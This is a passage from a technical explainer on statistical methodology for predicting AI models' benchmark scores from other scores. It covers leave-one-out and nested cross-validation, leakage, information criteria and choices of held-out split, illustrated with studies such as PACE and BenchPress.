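Leave-one-out seems to require five more fits for each candidate, but least squares has a shortcut. Let $e_i$ be the ordinary residual, the known target minus the fitted value. Let $h_{ii}$ be the leverage, the amount by which the fitted value for AI model $i$ rises when its target value rises by 1. The held-out residual is then

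$$t_i - \hat{t}_{(-i)} = \frac{e_i}{1 - h_{ii}}$$

where $\hat{t}_{(-i)}$ is the prediction from a fit without AI model $i$. To see why, replace $t_i$ with $\hat{t}_{(-i)}$ and fit all the points again. The altered point lies exactly on the curve fitted to the others, so the curve does not move, and its value at $x_i$ is $\hat{t}_{(-i)}$. But lowering the target by $t_i - \hat{t}_{(-i)}$ must lower the fitted value by $h_{ii}$ times as much. Therefore $\hat{t}_{(-i)} = \hat{t}_i - h_{ii}(t_i - \hat{t}_{(-i)})$, which rearranges to the formula.

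For the line, the leverage is $\frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x_i - 3)^2}{10}$. The quadratic has higher leverage everywhere, because it bends towards individual points.

| $x$ | $t$ | Line: residual | Line: leverage | Line: held-out residual | Quadratic: residual | Quadratic: leverage | Quadratic: held-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.60 | −2.00 | −0.23 | 0.89 | −2.00 |
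| 2 | 22 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 2.29 | 1.31 | 0.37 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 28 | −2.00 | 0.20 | −2.50 | −2.57 | 0.49 | −5.00 |
| 4 | 42 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 3.43 | 2.11 | 0.37 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 48 | −1.20 | 0.60 | −3.00 | −0.63 | 0.89 | −5.50 |
| RMSE | | 1.70 | | 2.69 | 1.63 | | 3.87 |

The quadratic has a slightly lower error than the line on the data used for fitting, 1.63 against 1.70. It can fit these data at least as well as the line because a line is a quadratic whose $x^2$ coefficient is zero. On held-out data, however, the line has the lower error, 2.69 against 3.87. The fifth AI model shows why the quadratic does worse there. The quadratic bends slightly downwards when fitted to all five points, but without the fifth it bends upwards, with a coefficient of +0.5 on $x^2$, and predicts 53.5 where the true value is 48. The line predicts 51.

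The same argument works for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, using ridge's own leverages. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) gives the equivalent shortcut for kernel ridge regression, a related but more flexible method. The shortcut fails if data from AI model $i$ was also used to choose the penalty or prepare the scores.

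### Leakage

Cross-validation measures prediction only if the held-out target values did not influence the fit. With score matrices, these values can easily leak into the fit because so much preparation is done before the regression.

Standardizing the target can cause leakage. Suppose an estimator ignores the proxies and predicts the target's average. In the example above, the average is 30 with the fifth AI model included and 25.5 without it, so the error on that AI model is 18 with leakage and 22.5 without. BenchPress standardizes the target column with the others, so a proper test must hide the target value before recalculating the column's mean and spread.

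Filling in missing proxy scores can also leak information about the hidden target value if the imputation uses a table that includes the target column. Factor models and capability indices have the same problem when the target is one of their component benchmarks.

A new AI model arrives with its proxy scores, so an analyst who plans to refit the index each time may use the held-out AI model's proxy scores in these steps, as long as its target value stays out. An analyst who plans to freeze the index should do so before adding the held-out AI model. Krstajic and colleagues also allow some preparation that ignores the target before the split, such as dropping columns that hardly vary.

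The most damaging leak is choosing benchmarks or test items by their correlation with the target on all the AI models. If the scores of 14 AI models on an item are noise, the chance that they correlate with the target beyond ±0.8 is about 0.06%. This will rarely happen among 20 benchmarks, but it will happen about 26 times among 44,000 test items. An analyst who picks those 26 items first and then cross-validates only the regression will see small errors from items that have no relation to the target. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, cite studies of gene data in which this mistake produced error estimates close to zero when there was nothing to predict.

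### Nested cross-validation

Choosing the candidate with the lowest cross-validated error is a form of fitting, so the winner's error tends to be too low, even when every candidate's cross-validation is free of leakage. Varma and Simon showed this with simulated datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. Any classifier would be wrong half the time on new data. But when they tuned two kinds of classifier by picking the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, that error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other.

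The winner's error is too low because each candidate's error is a noisy estimate, and the lowest of several is probably low by luck. If $k$ equally good candidates have independent error estimates, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the lowest is too low is $1 - (1/2)^k$, or 99.9% for ten candidates. Candidates tested on the same AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so the bias is smaller than it would be if their error estimates were independent. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of regressions in chemistry, notes that the bias may be negligible when there are only a few stable candidates.

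Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias by repeating the choice inside every fold:

1. Hold out one AI model. This is the outer loop.
2. On the remaining $n-1$, cross-validate every candidate at every setting and pick the winner. This is the inner loop.
3. Refit the winner on those $n-1$ AI models and predict the one held out.
4. Repeat for every AI model and average the errors.
5. To get the estimator for actual use, run the inner loop once on all $n$.

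For 14 AI models and a ridge regression with five possible penalties, step 2 needs 14 × 13 × 5 = 910 fits, which takes seconds. In Varma and Simon's simulation, nested cross-validation estimated the first classifier's error at 54.2% when the true error was 50%. The estimate was slightly too high because each fit used 39 samples instead of 40.

The winner may differ between outer folds, so the result is the error of the whole selection rule. Krstajic and colleagues credit the statistician Mervyn Stone with first distinguishing, in 1974, between using cross-validation to choose an estimator and using it to assess that choice. The distinction also affects the ranking, because comparing each method's best score favours methods with more settings. A method with fifty settings has more chances of a lucky score than a method with none. Cawley and Talbot recommend treating tuning as part of each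 method when comparing methods, as nested cross-validation does.

### A case with 14 AI models

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict scores on agentic benchmarks, where an AI model works through many steps with tools, for instance to fix a bug in a large program. One such evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. Their proxies were 100 quick test items, chosen separately for each target from a pool of more than 44,000 items in 19 ordinary benchmarks. They had 14 AI models and four targets, and tested the method by leave-one-out:

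1. Leave out one AI model.
2. For every item, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 AI models' scores on the item and on the target.
3. Pick some items by that correlation alone. Pick the others by the correlation multiplied by a measure of how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole pool.
4. Reduce each group of items to a few components and fit a penalized linear regression to the target.
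5. Average the two regressions' predictions for the AI model left out, using a tuned weight.

The table compares PACE with a lasso and a ridge regression that choose items and fit the target in one step. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign, in percentage points. The pairs columns show how often each method correctly predicted which of two AI models would score higher.

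| Target | PACE: error | Ridge: error | Lasso: error | PACE: pairs | Ridge: pairs | Lasso: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research tasks on the web) | 5.77 | 7.10 | 8.62 | 83.3% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 2.71 | 2.82 | 78.5% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 85.4% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests for bugs) | 5.12 | 8.03 | 7.77 | 90.1% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
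| Average | 3.80 | 5.16 | 5.69 | 84.4% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

On the data used for fitting, the lasso has the lowest average error (0.51), followed by ridge (0.82) and PACE (2.88). The held-out test reverses this ranking, as in the five-point example.

Each time Song and colleagues left out an AI model, they chose the items and calculated the components using only the other 13. This avoids the worst form of leakage, which matters a great deal with 44,000 items to choose from.

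Song and colleagues chose the penalty, the weight between the two regressions and the split of items between them by held-out error, but they describe no inner cross-validation loop, so the error of 3.80 may be somewhat too low. The ridge and lasso errors may be too low as well, because they were reported at whichever of five penalties gave the lowest leave-one-out error. PACE has more settings to tune, however, so it may have benefited more. The number of items seems to have been chosen fairly, since the headline result uses 100 items and 400 would have given a lower error (3.30).

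One design feature shows how much the tuning could matter. Instead of each AI model's target score, Song and colleagues used 300 versions of it, each calculated from a random resample of the target's tasks. They report that this cut the average error from 4.57 to 3.80, and explain it as protection against noise in the target. But in a linear least-squares fit,

$$\sum_{b=1}^{300}\left(f(x) - t^{(b)}\right)^2 = 300\left(f(x) - \bar{t}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

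where $\bar{t}$ is the average of the 300 versions and almost equal to the original score. Apart from that tiny difference, the resampling only makes the data count 300 times as much relative to the penalty. The gain probably comes from a weaker penalty, and if so, a tuned setting was worth 0.77 points, over half the gap between PACE and ridge.

The lasso with its heaviest penalty provides a baseline for judging PACE's error of 3.80 points. Its estimates had a rank correlation of zero with the true scores, yet their average error was only 7.49 points because the 14 AI models did not differ very much. PACE roughly halves that error, but most of the AI models have a close relative among the other 13.

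### Information criteria and generalised cross-validation

Other selection rules hold nothing out. They take the fit to the old data and add a charge for every parameter. For least squares with normally distributed errors, and leaving out constants that all candidates share, the best-known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and generalised cross-validation (GCV):

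$$\text{AIC} = n\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k \qquad \text{BIC} = n\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\log n \qquad \text{GCV} = \frac{\text{RSS}/n}{(1 - k/n)^2}$$

RSS is the sum of squared residuals and $k$ is the number of coefficients, including the constant. Lower values of AIC, BIC and GCV are better, and in the five-point example all three are lower for the line than for the quadratic. AIC is 9.3 against 10.9, and BIC is 8.5 against 9.7. GCV is the leave-one-out shortcut with every leverage replaced by the average leverage, $k/n$. Its square root is 2.83 for the line and 4.07 for the quadratic, close to the leave-one-out errors of 2.69 and 3.87.

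Bates and colleagues explain that AIC and its relatives estimate the error on new target values at the *same* proxy scores as the old AI models, whereas cross-validation estimates the error on AI models with new proxy scores. The two errors are nearly equal when there is plenty of data. With twelve AI models and eight proxies, under the same assumptions as before, the expected squared error is $1.67\sigma^2$ at the old proxy scores and $3.67\sigma^2$ at new ones. A criterion that estimates the first error therefore penalizes large regressions too little.

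BIC is instead meant to identify the true formula, assuming it is among the candidates. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) reviews the theory. Jun Shao showed in 1997 that in linear regression a rule finds the correct formula, given enough data, if its penalty per parameter keeps growing with $n$. BIC meets this condition, and so does cross-validation that leaves out nearly all the data each time. Leave-one-out and AIC do not, because they aim for low prediction error. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no rule can be certain to find the true formula in the long run and also achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. A straight line from an index to a laboratory trial is at best an approximation, so prediction is the relevant aim here. The familiar rule that BIC prefers smaller regressions than AIC holds only for eight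 or more AI models, because BIC's penalty per parameter, $\log n$, is below AIC's penalty of 2 for seven or fewer.

Cross-validation also has the practical advantage of needing no parameter count, so it can compare a ridge regression with a random forest. Arlot and Celisse add that Mallows' $C_p$, a close relative of AIC, assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, which percentages near 0 and 100 violate. But neither AIC nor leave-one-out cross-validation is reliable when there are very many candidates. Twenty benchmarks can form over a million subsets, and some of those will predict a dozen AI models well by chance.

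### How noisy the ranking is

Noise in the cross-validated error can change the order of the candidates, unlike a bias that they all share. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a flexible classifier on each one, reducing its cross-validated error step by step. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the average error on new data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning only fitted the classifier to chance patterns in the sample. On real datasets, this kind of overfitting often hurt performance by as much as competing methods differed. Most score matrices have far fewer than 64 AI models with a known target.

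The noise is hard to judge because the errors in different folds are not independent. With 14 AI models, any two leave-one-out fits share 12 of their 13 AI models, so one odd AI model can distort nearly all the predictions. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the $n$ errors divided by $\sqrt{n}$, ignores this and tends to be too small. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They propose a correction that they also call nested cross-validation, but it estimates the margin of error and does no tuning.

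They also prove that if the relation is linear with normal noise, then for a given set of proxy scores, the cross-validated error of ordinary least squares is statistically independent of the actual error of the regression fitted to those data. The cross-validated error instead tracks the average error over many datasets of the same kind. Cross-validation therefore ranks fitting methods, and the best method may still, by chance, produce a regression that predicts poorly.

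### Comparing two candidates on the same AI models

Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two estimators is easier than measuring the error of either. An AI model that is hard to predict raises the errors of both estimators, and much of this increase cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. A paired bootstrap therefore resamples the differences. For each AI model, the analyst calculates the difference between the two squared held-out errors. The analyst then draws $n$ of these differences at random with replacement, averages them, and repeats the draw thousands of times. The share of averages above zero indicates how stable the ranking is. If the data list an AI model at several effort settings, the analyst should draw all its rows together.

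In the five-point example, the quadratic's squared error minus the line's is 0, −0.85, 18.75, −0.44 and 21.25. The average is 7.7, but it is positive only because of two AI models. The quadratic can win a bootstrap resample only if neither of those two is drawn, and the probability of that is $(3/5)^5$, or 7.8%. The line therefore wins about 92% of the time. This percentage overstates the evidence for the line, because the bootstrap reuses the original predictions and treats the five differences as independent. Arlot and Celisse describe a variant of cross-validation that counts wins instead of averaging errors. Under that variant neither regression ranks higher, because each wins on two points and they tie on the other.

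When two candidates are this hard to separate, analysts often follow the one-standard-error rule and choose the simplest candidate whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. This helps them avoid choosing a more complex model that only fits noise better. Suppose regressions on one, two and three principal components have squared errors of 30, 26 and 25, and the standard error of the last figure is 3. Analysts would then choose two components, because that is the simplest model with an error of at most 28.

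In a ridge regression, a simpler model is one with a heavier penalty, and as in the earlier example, a heavier penalty lowers the estimates for the strongest new AI models. The rule's preference for simplicity can therefore become a preference for low estimates, which is rarely a safe default.

### The error measure and the target's scale

In the PACE results, which regression model does best can depend on the measure of error. On GAIA, PACE has a smaller mean absolute error than ridge, but ridge puts more pairs of AI models in the right order. On SWT-bench, the lasso beats ridge on both of those measures but has a lower rank correlation with the true scores (0.70 against 0.78). With 14 AI models and no error bars, some of these reversals may be due to chance, but the measures also assess different things. Unlike squared error, absolute error counts a miss of ten points the same as ten misses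 of one point. Rank-based measures depend only on the order of the scores, so an estimator that is 20 points too low for every AI model can have a perfect rank correlation.

The target's scale affects the ranking just as much. Suppose two held-out AI models truly score 50% and 98%. Estimator P predicts 56% and 98%, and estimator Q predicts 50% and 94%. In percentage points, Q has the smaller mean squared error, 8 against 18. On the logit scale, P has the smaller error, 0.03 against 0.65, because predicting 94% instead of 98% triples the failure rate.

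Time horizons raise the same problem. Predicting 2 hours for a true horizon of 1 hour is an error of 1 hour, and predicting 13 hours for a true horizon of 16 hours is an error of 3 hours. On a log scale the first error is larger, a factor of 2 compared with 1.23. Errors in raw hours therefore mostly measure how well a regression predicts horizons for the few AI models whose horizons are longest.

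Fitting on one scale and scoring on another introduces a bias as well. A regression on log time estimates the mean log time. If its errors on that scale are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, converting the estimate back to hours gives the median horizon, which is lower than the mean by a factor of $e^{s^2/2}$. When a typical error is a factor of two, the mean is 27% higher than the converted estimate. To compare candidates fitted on different scales, the analyst should convert all their predictions to one scale before calculating errors. AIC values from a raw target and a logged one are not comparable without a correction.

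Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps, so the matter can't be settled by choosing such a scale. A higher benchmark score usually indicates a more capable AI model, but equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in capability. Capability indices have intervals only because somebody assumed a particular S-shaped curve. Time horizons have a real zero and real units, but METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would be a larger gain than all previous progress in AI, whereas on a log scale it is 1.3 doublings.

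If Lewis is right, we cannot say which estimator has the smallest error *in capability*. But the target of a regression is usually more definite than capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises many of the same doubts but makes an exception for measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity. One example is the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, since ten percentage points are ten people in every hundred anywhere on the scale. For such a target, the error in its own units has a clear meaning. For an ordinary benchmark score, the analyst can rank the candidates on both the raw and the logit scale, and treat them as tied if the order changes.

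## Choosing what to hold out

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates how well a regression method predicts an AI model that is about as similar to the tested models as they are to one another. The AI model an analyst cares about may have closer relatives in the data, or none, and this can change how the regression methods rank.

In the invented table from the opening section, AI model C's rows at low and high effort are nearly identical, so an estimator can predict one fairly well by copying the other. It can't do this for AI model D, which has no near-duplicate row.

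Near-duplicates favour some methods more than others. Suppose a nearest-neighbour method has an average error of 2 points when a close relative of the test AI model is in the training data and 12 points when there is none, while ridge regression has errors of 5 and 7. If a share $q$ of the test AI models have a close relative, the average errors are

$$12 - 10q \quad\text{(nearest neighbour)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7 - 2q \quad\text{(ridge)}$$

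The nearest-neighbour method has the lower error whenever $q$ is above 5/8. At $q = 0.8$ its error is 4.0, compared with 5.4 for the other method, but for a new AI model without relatives its error is five points higher than the other method's.

### Six splits and the problems they imitate

| What the analyst holds out | Problem it imitates | Case | Near-duplicates left in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
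| Random cells | A developer skipped one benchmark on an otherwise well-tested AI model | (a) | Sibling AI models and sister benchmarks |
| Whole AI models at random | A new AI model no stronger or stranger than the old ones | (a) | Siblings |
| Whole developer families | The first AI model from an unfamiliar developer | (a), or (b) if it is also stronger | Rivals with similar scores |
| Whole benchmarks | A target that nobody has measured | (c) | Sister benchmarks, such as another year of the same contest |
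| Blocks of related benchmarks | An unmeasured target of an unfamiliar kind | (c) | Benchmarks with other labels but similar scores |
| Everything after a date | The next release | (b) | Predecessors, which the analyst will really have |

Hiding random cells is the natural test for case (a), but the hidden cells all come from the filled part of the score matrix, and the empty cells may be harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the same method to denser and sparser versions of their matrix. The median error was 3.8 points when the matrix was nearly half full and 4.9 points when it was 7.6% full.

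Holding out a developer's whole family removes related models from the data used to fit the regression only if the family labels are right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is labeled a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built it on Meta's Llama, so a test that holds out Meta's models still leaves a Llama-based model in that data.

Analysts use "holding out a benchmark" to describe two different procedures. Often they leave the benchmark out of the proxies but still fit the regression to old AI models' scores on it, which imitates case (a) or (b). To imitate case (c), they must hide every score on the benchmark, and then neither a regression nor BenchPress can estimate them. They can still check whether an index built from the other benchmarks ranks the AI models correctly. No way of splitting the data can measure the gap between the stand-in test and the real danger.

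A split by date is a backtest and is the closest match to case (b). Predecessors of the new AI model can stay in the training data because the analyst will also have them in real use. But the cutoff has to apply to everything, including the scores, the capability index and the choice of settings.

### Hidden cells: the BenchPress comparison

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of seven score transforms and 12 prediction methods on their 84-by-133 table, which was 23.3% full. They randomly hid half of each AI model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from other AI models' scores. Each combination made about 20,000 predictions. They used nested cross-validation to keep the test cells out of tuning.

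The table shows some of the results on the logit scale. Percentage error is the size of the error relative to the true score.

| Method | Median absolute error (points) | Median percentage error | Share of hidden cells predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 7.77% | 100% |
| Regression on one similar AI model at a time | 4.69 | 7.75% | 72% |
| Regression on one proxy at a time | 4.69 | 7.95% | 79% |
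| Soft-Impute, another low-rank method | 5.10 | 8.49% | 100% |
| The benchmark's average | 10.04 | 15.56% | 100% |

The two regressions skip cells when there is too little data to predict them. Those cells are probably harder to predict than average, so the regressions' errors may look smaller than they should. A fairer comparison would use only the cells that every method can predict.

The order of the top configurations means little, because the best 15 all have absolute errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points. Their order also depends on how much data is hidden. In the main test, BenchPress did about equally well with a ridge penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 (4.62 and 4.63). In the inner tuning loop, where fewer scores were available for fitting, the 0.1 penalty was clearly better (5.20 against 5.39).

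The result held up on a larger version of the table from August 2026, which had 129 AI models and 253 benchmarks. BenchPress had the lowest absolute error of 329 configurations, at 4.43 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran most of their stricter tests on BenchPress alone, so we don't know whether it would keep its lead under a different split. They also varied the number of dimensions in Soft-Impute after holding out the newest 17 AI models. Two dimensions still predicted best on the logit scale, but one, two and three were too close to separate on the raw scale. This was a mild test, because Soft-Impute could still use two thirds of the scores for each of the 17 models.

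They also ran the observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues on the hidden cells. Its median error was 5.94 points with the eight best-covered benchmarks and 12.17 with the whole table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider that method better suited to predicting a stronger AI model from weaker ones, which hidden cells do not test, so BenchPress's lead is evidence for case (a) only.

### Finding the near-duplicates

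Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed possible near-duplicates from the training data and measured how much worse BenchPress became. They identified the near-duplicates by similarity of scores and, separately, by label. The p-values below are for absolute error. Each is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no real effect. The researchers counted values below 0.01 as evidence of an effect.

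| Removed from the training data | p-value | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AI models whose scores correlate at 0.95 or more with the target AI model's | 0.004 | Yes |
| AI models from the same developer | 0.094 | No |
| Benchmarks whose scores correlate at 0.85 or more with the target benchmark's | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Benchmarks in the same category | 0.725 | No |

Splitting by developer or by subject may therefore leave the most useful near-duplicates in the training data. The evidence on developers is less clear than it looks in the table, because the p-value for percentage error was 0.011, just above the significance threshold.

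Similar columns are also very common. Of the 132 benchmarks that share at least five AI models with another benchmark, 127 have an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 with one or more of the benchmarks they share those models with. Some of these high correlations are due to chance in small samples. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web searching, but only five AI models, all leading ones, have scores on both. An analyst who groups benchmarks by correlation should therefore first require a reasonable number of shared AI models.

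### Later AI models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos backtested BenchPress on 27 AI models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier releases, revealed a few of the new AI model's scores as seeds and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one seed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

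Part of that improvement occurs because the median counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The median target had 34 scores. With five revealed, the reported error lies between the 12th and 13th smallest of the 29 errors on unrevealed scores. With ten revealed, it lies between the 7th and 8th smallest of 24. If errors are roughly normally distributed, the median error on unrevealed scores would be about 6 points with five revealed and 4.6 with ten. Grok 3 Beta is the most extreme case because it has only 21 scores. With ten revealed, its reported error of 0.5 points is the smallest of its eleven errors on unrevealed scores.

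The small gap between the 4.83 points and the 4.63 from the hidden-cell test does not show that predicting later AI models is only slightly harder. Besides the zeros, the two tests differ in how many scores they reveal. The average AI model in the hidden-cell test kept about 15 scores, three times as many as in the five-seed backtest.

The backtest also uses some information that an analyst would not have had at the time. The cutoff applies to the release dates of AI models, so the training data can include an older AI model's score on a benchmark that appeared later. The researchers had also already chosen BenchPress's settings using the full table, which included the 27 targets.

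Another of their experiments shows that the age of the data matters. They predicted the newest third of the AI models from either the oldest or the middle third, with three seeds each, and the middle third gave lower errors (p = 0.002).

### Stronger AI models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) directly tests whether the order of methods changes. It compares 11 methods for estimating an AI model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions, using 19 benchmarks that each have results for at least 84 AI models. This task differs from predicting one benchmark from others, but most of the methods are the same kinds of regression.

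They split the AI models in two ways. The random split used three quarters of the AI models for fitting and the rest for testing. The split by strength used the weakest half for fitting and the strongest 30% for testing. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Random split | Stronger AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random question sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
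| Ridge regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Linear regression and question set optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear regression on representative questions | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| PCA imputation | 3.7 | 14.9 |
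| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Weighted average of representative questions | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.03, so a method's rank on the random split gives practically no information about its rank for stronger AI models. The method in the top row uses cross-validation to choose among its 10,000 question sets. It ranks first on the random split, but its error for stronger AI models is nearly three times that of a plain average.

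Adding questions does not fix the regressions' errors on stronger AI models. Going from 50 questions to 200 cuts the plain average's error on these models from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but cuts the error of ridge regression on random questions only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of ridge regression's error comes from applying a formula fitted to weak AI models to strong ones.

AIPW avoids this by checking its predictions against the new AI model's own answers. It uses the older AI models' answers to predict whether the new one will get each question right. Its estimate simplifies to

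$$\hat{p}_{\text{all}} + (s_{50} - \hat{p}_{50})$$

where $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the average prediction over all questions, $\hat{p}_{50}$ the average prediction over the 50 questions the AI model has answered, and $s_{50}$ its actual score on those 50. If the predictions are 10 points too low everywhere, the bracket adds the 10 points back. This correction is possible only when testers can run part of the target test. For a laboratory trial that nobody has run on the new AI model, $s_{50}$ does not exist.

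The split by strength is a harder test than most real releases, because it leaves out the AI models between the median and the top 30%, while a new release usually has slightly weaker predecessors. In the BenchPress backtest, some of the later AI models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were small and weaker than many earlier releases. These differences may explain why Zhang and colleagues found a collapse that did not appear in the backtest, but another possible reason is that the backtest also had each new AI model's scores on other benchmarks.

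Prediction error depends on an AI model's similarity to other models as well as its strength. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two AI models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. Ridge regression on random questions made larger errors for less similar AI models, with a correlation below −0.2 between similarity and error on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW's errors also tended to be larger for these models, since its predictions are less useful for an unfamiliar AI model.

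### Unseen tasks

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) held out tasks as well as AI models. They ran 65 AI models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and randomly split the AI models 20 times into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing. For each test AI model, they predicted scores on 112 tasks from its answers to questions in other tasks.

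Their method extends item response theory to several abilities. The probability that AI model $m$ answers question $x$ correctly is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_m + \Theta_m \cdot K_x - \delta_x)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is a general ability, $\Theta_m$ a list of three more specific ones, $K_x$ the question's reliance on each of those three, $\delta_x$ its difficulty and $\alpha_x$ its slope. After each answer, the program picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. With 16 questions the average error on the 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points, and with 128 it was below 6.

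These tasks were new only to the 10 test AI models. The other 55 had already answered every question in them, and the program got each question's difficulty from those answers. The test therefore imitates case (a), where other AI models have taken the target, and gives no evidence about case (c). Near-duplicates probably remained too, because the 163 tasks came from only 27 datasets and the random division could put tasks from one dataset on both sides. Krumdick and colleagues also excluded AI models trained to reason at length from their main analysis.

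The accuracy ranking of the methods changed here with the amount of data on the new AI model. A separate ridge regression for each task was less accurate than the item response method with few questions, but more accurate with 1,024 questions chosen in advance. Ridge regression also did best when all the questions came from a single task. The item response method gained most from questions spread over many tasks.

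### Estimators that arrive already trained

A large language model can also serve as the estimator, but its training data may include the scores that a split of the matrix hides. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar AI models and had it predict the hidden scores. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the AI models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them. Some of the difference may come from legitimate knowledge, such as what a benchmark tests, but some may come from memorized scores. A fair test needs scores published after the estimator's training data ends.

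Training on artificial data avoids this kind of leakage. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on more than a million random tables with missing entries. The network then fills in a real table without further fitting. On AI benchmark scores, at a budget of 15, its $R^2$ was higher than that of kernel ridge regression on the BenchPress data and a merged dataset, but lower on MMLU and on MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. Which of two methods does better can thus depend on the dataset as well as on the split.

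### Forecasts from a release date

Some forecasts concern AI models that do not exist yet, so they have no scores to use as proxies. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods for this problem on 38 AI models and six benchmarks. A one-step method fits an S-curve directly from the release date, or from the logarithm of training computation, to the benchmark score. A two-step method first fits a line from the same input to a measure of general capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The capability measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

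The second step does not make the final curve any more flexible. With $x$ for the input and $z = cx + d$ for capability,

$$\sigma(ez + f) = \sigma\big(ecx + (ed + f)\big)$$

which is again an S-curve in $x$ with two free numbers. The methods differ in the data that determine those numbers. One-step methods use only frontier AI models, meaning those that no AI model with a lower value of the input outscored. Two-step methods fit the line to the frontier but the S-curve to all the AI models, so the S-curve has more data behind it.

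Pimpale and colleagues sorted the AI models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted on the first group and tested on the second, then fitted on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
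| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through the principal component performed best, and the two-step design helped in three of the four comparisons. But these results are based on very few AI models. The three test groups contained only 28 or 29 models in total, and only those on the frontier counted. The average excluded any group with no frontier models. Some test windows covered just two months. Which models are on the frontier also depends on the input, so the two columns may not cover the same models.

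The choice of test cases also affected the comparison between inputs. When Pimpale and colleagues tested direct S-curves on all the later AI models, training computation predicted scores better than release date did, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. When they tested only frontier models, the two inputs were almost equally accurate.

They used the second-best method, the Elo route, for the actual forecasts because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified and 66% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For agents with a simple setup, they forecast 54% and 55%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

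Nobody seems to have published a check of all these forecasts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the 87% forecast was several points too high. That error is within the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. It is weak evidence of whether the backtest ranked the six methods correctly, because testing the ranking would require forecasts from the other five.

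### The price of a realistic split

A more realistic split usually leaves fewer independent test cases. BenchPress made about 20,000 predictions per method in its hidden-cell test, but its backtest had only 27 AI models. With five seeds, the models' errors ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano to 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average error over the 27 models has a standard error of about 0.22 points, more than four times the gap between the first and fifteenth best configurations in the hidden-cell test. A paired comparison would cancel some of that noise, but probably not enough to distinguish the top configurations.

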